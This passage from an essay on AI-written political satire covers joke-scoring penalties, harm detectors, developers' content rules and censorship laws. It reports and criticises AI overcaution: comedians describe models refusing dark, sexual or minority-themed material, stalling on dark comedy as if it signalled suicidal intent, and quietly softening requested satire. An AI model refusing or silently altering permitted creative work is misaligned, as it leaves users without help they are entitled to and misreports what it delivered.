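|---|---|---|---|---|
| "…he needed to arrive this year." | 7.00 | 7.00 | **7.00** | **7.00** |
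| "…the replacement bus was full." | 6.80 | 6.80 | 6.80 | 6.80 |
| "…the ticket office couldn't understand a word he said." | **7.30** | **7.10** | 6.90 | 6.50 |
| "…in his country, people ride on the roof." | 6.80 | 6.58 | 6.35 | 5.90 |
| "…planes are quicker." | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The choice changes when $\lambda$ exceeds $(7.3-7.0)/0.8=0.375$. At $\lambda=1$, the penalty exactly cancels the judge's bonus, so the punchlines rank by quality.

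The weight $\lambda$ needed to reject a stereotyped joke depends on the other drafts, because a penalty can only affect the choice among jokes the model has already written. Without the first two punchlines, the ticket-office joke would compete with "planes are quicker" and would win until $\lambda$ reached about 5.4. A flat ban on stereotypes would pick the joke about planes, which is harmless but barely funny.

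The penalty also depends on the scorer recognising stereotypes. Because the ticket-office joke has no hostile words, a careless scorer might give it a stereotype score of 0.2 instead of 0.8. The penalty's weight would then have to exceed 1.5 to change the choice, four times the earlier threshold.

For larger sets of drafts, assume again that both scores follow bell curves with correlation $\rho$, and rescale them to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The chosen joke then has an expected humour score and stereotype score of

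$$\frac{e_n(1-\lambda\rho)}{\sqrt{1+\lambda^2-2\lambda\rho}}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{e_n(\rho-\lambda)}{\sqrt{1+\lambda^2-2\lambda\rho}},$$

where $e_n$ is, as before, how far the best of $n$ random draws lies above the average. With 50 drafts and the correlation of 0.10 from Dogra and colleagues' labels, a weight of 0.1 would bring stereotypes back to the average at almost no cost in humour. A weight of 0.5 would take them 0.84 standard deviations below it, while the humour score would fall only from 2.25 to 1.99.

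No published study appears to have tested such a penalty on jokes. Dogra and colleagues call for systems that trade humour off against safety, but did not build one. A first test would take little work, because they already have five punchlines for each setup and could try different weights without writing new jokes.

For political satire, what the penalty measures matters as much as its weight. A penalty on stereotypes does not change the railway joke's score, but a penalty on insults, or on any mention of a real person, would push the system towards the joke about the replacement bus. Choosing the weight is also a value judgement, which a developer could make alone or leave to the communities that will read the jokes.

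### Word lists and headline rules

Word lists are the simplest form of outer regulation. Veale describes WordFilter, which the programmer Darius Kazemi wrote for automated accounts on Twitter. It rejects any text that contains a listed string of letters, even inside a longer word, so it blocks the name of the English town Scunthorpe. It also blocks "idiot" and "lunatic", which a satirist might want to use about a minister. Coca-Cola used a longer list for a 2016 advertising campaign. A journalist ran a dictionary through it and found that it rejected "igloo", "taco" and "capitalism".

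Word lists also miss a lot of offensive content. One account that Veale discusses recommended books with sarcastic comparisons, and claimed to have become "as emotional as a woman" only after reading *Hamlet*. None of these words is offensive on its own. The account's filter caught a comparison that used the word "rape", but let through one that joked about the Holocaust.

Kazemi's best-known account came closer to political satire. It swapped names between real news headlines, and Veale recalls one in which a prominent politician "opens up to third-party developers", as if selling access. Its words came from newspapers, so a list of banned words would have caught very little. But Kazemi noticed that putting a man's name into a headline about a woman's dress produced jokes at the expense of transgender people, so he banned swaps between men and women. The rule can be applied without understanding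 the joke, but it also blocks harmless swaps, such as a male minister with a female banker. Veale doesn't say how many good or bad headlines the rule removed.

### Can models detect a harmful joke?

A language model can process a whole joke, so it should identify harmful jokes better than a word list does. Sharshar and colleagues tested this with *Harm or Humor*, a collection that includes 2,000 English and 1,000 Arabic written jokes. Seven native Arabic speakers who were also fluent in English labelled every joke as safe, overtly harmful (the harm is obvious) or covertly harmful (the reader has to work it out). They labelled 917 of the English jokes safe, 802 covert and 281 overt, and 546 of the Arabic jokes safe, 274 covert and 180 overt.

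Sharshar and colleagues report how much harm each model caught. They don't report how many safe jokes it wrongly flagged, but that number can be calculated from their accuracy figures and joke counts.

| Model | English: covert caught | English: overt caught | English: safe flagged | Arabic: covert caught | Arabic: overt caught | Arabic: safe flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 90% | 8% | 72% | 86% | 12% |
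| GPT-4o | 79% | 79% | 5% | 47% | 66% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | 69% | 4% | 62% | 78% | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65% | 57% | 1% | 48% | 69% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 75% | 83% | 5% | 43% | 62% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 83% | 96% | 19% | 55% | 77% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 47% | 2% | 42% | 57% | 23% |
| ALLaM-7B | 88% | 99% | 44% | 92% | 98% | 76% |

GPT-5.2 was the most accurate model in both languages, but it still missed 97 covertly harmful English jokes and 77 covertly harmful Arabic ones. ALLaM, a model specialised in Arabic, caught nearly all the harmful Arabic jokes, but only because it flagged almost everything, including three quarters of the safe jokes. Gemini 3 Pro hardly ever flagged a safe joke but missed half of the covertly harmful Arabic ones. These models are about a year old or more, and current ones may do better.

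Even GPT-5.2's 8% false-alarm rate would be a nuisance in practice. More than half of the English jokes in the test are harmful, but the share is probably lower among the jokes a satirist writes. If 50 of 1,000 jokes were harmful, GPT-5.2 would, at the same rates, catch about 44 of them and flag about 72 harmless ones, so most of its warnings would be false.

### Why detectors miss covert harm and flag satire

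Covert harm is hard to detect because the text doesn't state the offensive idea. The punchline of one Arabic joke is that a clever Upper Egyptian and Superman are both fictional. It contains no explicit insult, so a detector has to infer that the joke implies everyone from Upper Egypt is stupid. The accent joke works the same way. Arabic text may also be in a dialect unfamiliar to the detector. All the general-purpose models in the table missed covert harm in Arabic more often than overt harm.

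In English the pattern is less clear. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o did about equally well on overt and covert harm, and the two Gemini models caught covert harm more often. This may be partly because a model can understand a joke but disagree with its label. The annotators labelled a mild pun about a penis having its "ups and downs" as overtly harmful. GPT-5.2 recognised the innuendo but called the joke harmless because it demeans nobody.

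Detectors also flag harmless jokes because of single words. GPT-5.2 flagged the pun "What do fat computers eat? Megabytes." as body-shaming. Detectors are especially likely to make this error with satire because it often repeats the view it attacks.

> Leader who wants foreigners out asks foreign surgeon to hurry

The headline's target is the politician's hypocrisy, but a detector that reacts to "foreigners out" would treat it as an attack on immigrants. To judge the headline correctly, the detector has to identify the target. Llama 3.1 8B, which detected only 31% of the covert English harm, is also one of the small models that did badly when Gupta and colleagues asked them to name the targets of satirical news.

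*Harm or Humor* can't measure how often detectors wrongly flag satire, because it has no separate category for satire. Its English jokes are mostly puns and other wordplay. Its annotation guideline counts a joke as harmful if it includes sexual, violent, racial, religious, historical or disability-related themes that could cause discomfort. Elsewhere in the paper, Sharshar and colleagues write that a harmful joke must use such themes to demean or target someone. Under the guideline's broader wording, a joke about a government's conduct of a war would be harmful because of its subject, and a detector that followed that wording perfectly would block a great deal of legitimate satire.

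### Discussing the joke with the writer

Veale argues that neither inner nor outer regulation is enough, and that a system should discuss possible offence with its users. Explaining a joke is easier for a model than inventing one, and the writer can disagree with the explanation. He contrasts this approach with Twitter's, which penalised an automated account for a post describing colours as "redneck-red" and "ass-brown" but sent only a general list of banned conduct. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, rated the post 6 or 7 out of 10 for offensiveness and named the words that might offend.

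In another example, Veale asked about a joke in which it takes no potatoes to kill an Irishman. ChatGPT first gave a vague reply about historical stereotypes. When pressed, it linked the joke to the Great Famine of the nineteenth century, and it later rated the joke 8 or 9 out of 10. Veale, who is Irish, respects the reasoning but finds the joke amusing, and a filter set to block anything rated above 7 would have blocked it.

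A conversation with the writer can also supply facts missing from the text. A model asked to polish the line about the minister cancelling a track inspection could ask whether he really cancelled it. If he didn't, the writer could drop the claim or exaggerate it until nobody would believe it.

This safeguard has the weakest evidence of any. Veale presents five worked examples, none about a politician's conduct, and includes no harmless jokes for comparison, so a model that found something offensive in every text would have done just as well. He didn't test whether writers changed their jokes after reading an explanation, or whether readers liked the new versions better. Twitter also objected to the post about colours, but the company never explained its decision, so its objection doesn't confirm ChatGPT's rating.

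A conversation also helps only if the writer is willing to listen. The Swiss pensioner who asked Grok for a vulgar roast of a minister wanted the insults, and a warning might not have changed his mind. When a chatbot replies directly on a social network, or an agent posts by itself, nobody reads a warning before the joke is public, so only safeguards that work without a human writer can help.

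## What do refusals cost, and who should set the limits?

A refusal stops even a user who would ignore a warning. It also stops people who mean no harm. Comedians write risky jokes for a living, so they can describe what they lose when a model refuses.

### Twenty comedians and their complaints

For *A Robot Walks into a Bar*, Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues (2024) ran three-hour workshops with 20 professional comedians who already used AI in their work. Ten attended at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe in August 2023, and ten took part online later. Each comedian spent about 45 minutes alone with a model, trying to write material they would be comfortable performing, then filled in questionnaires and joined an hour-long group discussion. The Edinburgh group used ChatGPT-3.5, and the others used their own accounts with ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 or Google's Bard, which ran on an early Gemini model.

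In one questionnaire, participants rated the models as creative tools, giving them an average of 54.6 on a scale where 50 is mediocre and 90 is excellent. The later groups gave higher scores than the Edinburgh group (60 versus 50), but with ten people on each side the difference was not significant. Most participants enjoyed the session, but most felt no pride in the results.

Six of the comedians called the models' writing bland or generic, which was their most common complaint about its quality. One described it as "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist". More detailed prompts rarely helped. The comedians found the models useful for a quick first draft or the structure of a scene, but usually had to supply the punchline themselves.

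The models also refused to help with sexual material, dark humour and offensive jokes. One participant who writes dark comedy said the model seemed to treat the material as a sign of suicidal thoughts and stopped helping. Others objected that the models refuse too early. Comedians often write something too cruel, see what is funny about it and then soften it. A refusal at the start removes the step where they find the joke, even if the finished version would have offended nobody.

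The most serious complaint was that models treated minority identities as a problem. One participant asked for a comic monologue about Asian women and received a statement about respect and inclusion. Another pointed out that the model had written a monologue from a white man's perspective when asked. A third said the model removed gay language from their material, and a fourth had to find substitutes for "white supremacy" and "terrorist". The last restriction directly affects political satire, because a comedian can hardly mock extremists without naming them.

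When the models did write about other cultures, they made only superficial changes. One comedian switched the whole conversation to Indian languages, but the model still called the characters Maria, Evan and Lexi.

Mirowski and colleagues expected complaints about blandness, stereotypes, censorship and missing context, and asked about these topics in the discussions. They acknowledge that such questions can influence the answers. But their choice of participants probably reduced criticism, since comedians who already use AI are likely to be kinder to it than their colleagues. To keep everyone anonymous, the researchers collected no demographic data, so they can't compare how often minority and majority comedians met refusals. The workshops are good evidence of the kinds of loss that refusals cause, but a sample of twenty people is too small to show how common each kind is.

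### Do later models still behave this way?

Nobody appears to have repeated the workshops with current models, but other evidence suggests that some of the complaints are out of date. GPT-4o's roasts scored about as well as televised ones in the blind comparison by Lemmens and colleagues, so its writing is probably not consistently bland. But Kim and colleagues still found unequal treatment of identities in models from 2025. Refusals of political material vary widely between models, as the Oversight Board found in March 2026 using flyers and limericks.

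A more recent survey gives some idea of how many performers still meet refusals. Cui and colleagues questioned 45 stand-up comedians aged 20 to 59 from one comedy community that performs in Chinese and English. Their experience ranged from fewer than 50 performances to more than 300. Of the comedians, 71.1% used models to refine or review their scripts, 46.7% used them to find ideas, and 64.4% intended to use them more in future.

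Among those who used AI, 31.4% had met a safety refusal, 25.7% occasionally and 5.7% frequently. These figures fit 11 people out of 35, with nine meeting refusals occasionally and two frequently. Even if the 35 were a random sample of comedians, the true share who had met a refusal could plausibly be between 19% and 48%.

The figure counts people, so it can't be read as the share of requests that models refuse. If a model refuses each request independently with probability $r$, the chance that someone meets at least one refusal in $n$ requests is

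$$1-(1-r)^n.$$

If the comedians had made 20 requests each, a result of 31.4% would mean that models refused about one request in 54. If they had made 100 each, it would mean about one in 266. The survey doesn't report how many requests they made, what the refused scripts contained or whether the refusals were justified.

Comedians who had met refusals were more eager than the others to increase their use of models. Cui and colleagues conclude that refusals don't discourage people, and suggest that comedians may struggle to notice unsafe material in their own scripts. A simpler explanation is that enthusiasts make more requests and so meet more refusals. The models may also have misjudged the scripts, as they apparently did with the comedian whose dark material they treated as a cry for help.

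### When is it right to refuse?

A model has to weigh two possible mistakes, writing a harmful joke and refusing a harmless one. Let $p$ be the probability that a joke would do harm, $H$ the size of that harm, and $C$ the loss when the model refuses a harmless joke. Refusing is better when

$$pH>(1-p)C,\quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{C}{C+H}.$$

If doing harm is nine times as bad as refusing a harmless joke, a model should refuse any joke with more than a 10% chance of doing harm. If the two are equally bad, the threshold rises to 50%. People who argue about refusals usually disagree about how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, or how much is lost by refusing a harmless joke.

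A popular model's scale multiplies both offensive jokes and wrongful refusals. People who favour caution often point out that a comedian who misjudges a joke offends one room, while a model may repeat the mistake for everyone who makes a similar request. If a model wrote a million political jokes a day and one in a hundred insulted an ethnic group, that would make 10,000 insults a day. But if it wrongly refused one in a hundred of a million requests, it would also turn away 10,000 people a day. Scale therefore makes it more important to set the threshold correctly, but it doesn't justify refusing more.

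A better argument for caution is that an offensive joke can be harder to undo than a refusal. Someone who meets a refusal can write the joke alone or try another model, but a target can't make readers forget an insult. One reply is that a joke in a private chat hasn't reached its target yet, and somebody still has to choose to publish it. That is true for a comedian drafting a routine, but not when a chatbot posts directly to a social network, as Grok does on X.

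Models also get very little information about the audience. A comedian in the workshops complained that a model is "everywhere and nowhere all at once". A joke about a derailment might have a 30% chance of hurting someone if it goes to the general public, but only a 5% chance at a dark-comedy night where the audience knows what to expect. If a model should refuse any joke with more than a 10% chance of hurting someone, it should refuse in the first case and write the joke in the second. A model that can't distinguish the two cases will make the same decision in both, and one of those decisions will be wrong.

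Opponents of refusals answer that the user usually knows the audience and can describe it. Users can lie about this, but the lie would matter less if they then had to perform the joke in front of the people it might hurt.

A comedian answers to an audience, which can boo, demand an explanation or stay away next time. Mirowski and colleagues concede that a comedian can take responsibility for offensive language, and can sometimes claim to belong to the group in question, while a model can do neither. A model that used a slur some gay people have reclaimed might therefore offend people who would accept it from a gay comedian. But the user of a writing tool can take responsibility for the joke, as one of their participants did: "the responsibility for what we do with that material is on me". This is convincing when the user publishes under a real name, but much less so when the account is anonymous.

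The strongest reason to give $C$ a high value is that satire helps people hold the powerful to account. Ridicule can draw attention to a minister's hypocrisy when a factual report would go unnoticed. Advocates of caution can fairly reply that satirists managed without language models for centuries, and no study cited here shows that a refusal kept a piece of satire from the public. The losses comedians describe are mainly wasted time, frustration and duller drafts.

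Professionals may lose least, though, because a good satirist can finish the joke without help. Someone with a grievance against the railways but no gift for comedy may have to give up, and so may someone writing in a second language. The comedians who wrote partly or wholly in languages other than English gave the models higher scores as creative tools. The group was very small, but the result suggests that the people who benefit most from a model's help may also lose most when it refuses.

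Refusals can also silence the groups they are supposed to protect, as the participant who asked for a monologue about Asian women found. The model could have written a monologue about an overbearing boss or a terrible date without using a stereotype. It had no way to check who was asking, and a racist could have made the same request, but a racist would have had little use for the result. Judging the joke instead of the group named in the request would have removed most of the conflict between critics and defenders of this refusal.

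### What do developers' own rules allow?

Developers make most of these decisions in advance, and some publish their rules. OpenAI's are in the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. These written rules became more permissive after the workshops. In February 2025 the company added a commitment to intellectual freedom, which OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes as letting people "explore, debate, and create without arbitrary restrictions".

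The version of the Model Spec that OpenAI (2025) published in October gives every instruction a level of authority. Root rules come only from the Spec itself, and nobody can override them. System rules, which only OpenAI can change, come next, followed by instructions from developers who build products on the model, and then instructions from users. Guidelines come last, and context alone can override them. For example, a request to talk like a pirate is enough to permit swearing.

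OpenAI's rule against hateful content is a root rule. It bans slurs, insults and "any language that demeans or dehumanizes" when directed at protected groups. The rule against abusing individuals is at user level, so a user can set it aside by explicitly asking for abuse that breaks no higher rule. In one example, a user writes "I'm a short and balding computer science professor. Roast me". The approved answer mocks the user's height and hairline, and a refusal counts as a violation.

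These rules would probably apply to requests for political jokes as follows.

| Request | Relevant rule | Can the user override it? | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The joke about the minister flying to a rail summit | OpenAI allows political content for a broad audience | No need | The model writes it |
| A harsh roast of the minister's work | No gratuitous abuse of individuals | Yes, by asking for it | The model writes it |
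| The joke about the minister's accent | No hateful content about protected groups | No | The model declines or offers another joke |
| Jokes that use young Britons' money worries to turn them against the government | No political manipulation of specific groups | No | The model declines or offers jokes for everyone |

The accent joke is the least certain case. OpenAI's list of protected groups includes race, religion, gender, sexual orientation and disability, and ends with "etc.", so a model has to work out whether mocking an accent demeans people for their origin. The roast is also harder to judge than OpenAI's example because the minister, unlike the professor in that example, did not ask to be mocked. Still, the two rules roughly separate good satire of a minister from bad. A user could get a vulgar roast of a finance minister's budget, but not the sexist abuse in the Swiss case.

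OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec, with a major update on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need "good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". The company organised the new version around five values, including harm minimisation and faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a new default on following relevant social norms. This default could help a model recognise that a joke comes too soon after a disaster, but it could also make it too respectful in places where people rarely mock politicians.

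Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found that the update left the previous version's order of authority fundamentally unchanged, and that users can still override user-level rules. The distinction between hateful content and a requested roast therefore probably remains. He also quotes a new warning about "a model that privately decides what someone 'really' wants", which OpenAI regards as a route to paternalism. A model that answers a request for biting satire with gentle whimsy, and doesn't mention the change, fits that description.

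Anthropic relies less on rules than OpenAI does. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's "principles and rules of action" with the emphasis on character and virtue in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its model should behave and why. Anthropic has also published more specific instructions for its chat apps. In system prompts from late 2025, it told Claude to be wary of humour based on stereotypes, including those of majority groups, and to avoid creative writing about real, named public figures. The first instruction would stop the accent joke. Read literally, the second would also stop the joke about the same minister's flight and nearly all other satire of politicians.

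Models don't always follow the rules published for them. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes OpenAI admitting that the models people use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Mowshowitz adds that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach a model little about difficult cases. A joke about a foreign-born minister on the day of a derailment would be a much more useful example than one about a balding professor.

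### One set of rules for everyone?

An advantage of global rules is that everybody can read them, and a user who meets an unreasonable refusal can point to the rule the model broke. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents publication as part of building AI "that more people can access, understand, and help shape". But the company still makes the final decision, so readers may understand a rule without being able to change it.

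A single standard of taste also tends to produce bland jokes. Imagine 20 communities that each find one joke in ten unacceptable, independently of the others. If a model avoids every joke that any of them rejects, it can write only

$$0.9^{20}\approx 12\%$$

of the original jokes. Real communities share many of their objections, so the share would be higher, but it would still shrink with every community added. The developer could instead allow any joke that most communities accept, but then a small community would have to put up with jokes it hates. One comedian in the workshops made a similar point, that material meant to suit every audience is likely to be "nobody's favorite thing".

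User settings avoid much of this problem. Several workshop participants wanted to control the filters themselves, which would let a comedian who writes dark material turn off protections meant for other people. But users can accept offence only on their own behalf. The professor can agree to jokes about his hairline, but nobody can agree to racist jokes on behalf of the people being mocked. Settings are therefore a good way to control swearing, darkness and how harshly a model treats a politician's conduct, but a poor way to decide whether it may demean a group.

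### Letting communities decide

Mirowski and colleagues propose community-based alignment, which means training a model to follow the values of a particular community. They argue that developers currently train models on feedback that is supposed to represent everyone, without considering who is telling a joke to whom. Under their proposal, a community would first agree on its values and on what language it accepts, perhaps through a democratic process. It would then adapt a model using only jokes and ratings from its own members. Developers already offer ways to train existing models further on new text, so the researchers consider the technology available. They expect it to be harder to collect the data responsibly and decide who controls it.

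A group of Tamil comedians could use this method to build a model that reflects which politicians their audience recognises and which insults are affectionate. They would also keep control of the material they contributed, which matters to people who fear that AI companies will copy their style.

The proposal needs a way to handle communities that enjoy jokes about outsiders. Mirowski and colleagues acknowledge that making a small community responsible for preventing harm is risky, and suggest that it could hold its members accountable. They also assume that comedians share some values, such as not harming the audience. But the target of a joke is often not in the audience. A club of native-born commuters might rate the accent joke highly and harm nobody in the room. The researchers exclude comedy that spreads hateful stereotypes from their argument because they regard it as hate speech,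 but communities disagree most about what counts as hate speech. The scorer that Dogra and colleagues trained on Reddit votes shows the risk of relying on one community's taste, because it learned that taste and gave toxic jokes higher scores.

Communities also have minorities of their own. A model trained on the average of ratings given by Tamil comedians may learn to ignore the views of the women among them. Someone also has to decide who counts as a member. These problems don't rule out the proposal, but because of them a community needs outside limits on how it treats other people. A workable division would let communities choose references, language and tone, while a global rule continued to ban abuse of groups.

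Community-based models could also conflict with OpenAI's ban on content "specifically designed to manipulate" a group's political views. A satirist writing for Tamil voters uses what those voters know and care about, and a model could easily mistake the resulting satire for an attempt to manipulate them.

### Leaving it to an editor

Unlike these systems, human editors know that three people died this morning, can phone someone to check whether the minister cancelled an inspection, and can put their name or their publication's name to the result. If a model writes 50 headlines for a satirical website, the editor can discard 49. Any offensive jokes among those do no harm if nobody else sees them, so a model working for an editor can take more risks than one that publishes by itself.

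Editors have blind spots too. A British editor might approve the joke about the president appointing "two more cousins" without realising that "cousins" refers to an ethnic group in the president's country. An editor who has read 49 jokes about a minister may also have become used to insults that would shock a reader. Asking someone from the group or country concerned would help with both problems, though small publishers may find this hard to arrange. Most people who ask a chatbot for a joke have no editor and must rely on their own judgement.

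### A state that forbids mocking its leader

Regional versions of a model are attractive for humour because they can adapt language, references and sensitivity to local readers. For its own consumer products, OpenAI commits to letting such versions change only guidelines, except where the law requires more. A regional ChatGPT could therefore swear less by default, but local disapproval would not be enough to ban jokes about politicians. Mowshowitz found that the set of principles containing this commitment was unchanged in the 2026 version.

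The exception for legal compliance is the difficult part. Suppose a president has made it a crime to mock him, and a user in his country asks for a joke about the trains he promised and never built. Under the 2025 rules, the model should follow local law, but it must say in each response what kind of content it left out and why.

> I can explain what happened to the railway plan, but I have left out jokes about the president because the law here bans them.

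Telling the user that the law is responsible for the refusal is far better than writing a limerick in praise of the president, which would hide the censorship. The user can then look for the joke elsewhere. But a government that jails people for jokes may also object to the notice. The developer would then have to break the law, break its own rule or leave the country.

A company can have reasonable grounds for complying with the law. A joke could send the user to prison, and if the company doesn't comply, the government might block a service that people also use for medical questions and schoolwork. The police might also be able to arrest the company's local employees. But a company that complies helps the government protect the president from his critics. A warning about the law would protect the user better than a refusal, because the user could then decide whether to take the risk. The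 danger to employees and the threat of a block are stronger reasons to comply, but they apply only when the government enforces the law against the company.

OpenAI's rules don't resolve this conflict. They require models to follow local law in a way that is consistent with the company's fundamental principles, one of which is that it won't allow people to use its models for "eroding participation in civic processes". A law against mocking the president arguably erodes that participation. OpenAI also encourages outside developers to follow its limits on regional versions but doesn't require them to, and developers' instructions outrank users'. Even where no law requires it, a company friendly to the president could apparently build a chatbot on an OpenAI model and tell it never to joke about him.

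The other proposals have the same problem. A user setting is useless if the law overrides it, and an editor in the country would face the same prosecutors. Community-based alignment could be worse than an open ban. If raters fear punishment, they will mark every joke about the president as unacceptable, and a model trained on their answers will learn the president's rule as if it were the community's taste. The developer would not know that anything was missing, so users would see no notice.

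The best available compromise is for a developer to resist such laws where it can and otherwise comply as narrowly as possible. It should restrict only what an enforceable order covers, disclose each omission, and keep the restriction out of the underlying model's training so that it doesn't affect people elsewhere. The Oversight Board's requests came from Australia, yet many models refused more often when such laws protected the target in their home country. An exile in Sydney who asks for a joke about their home country's president is breaking no law there, and the model should write it.
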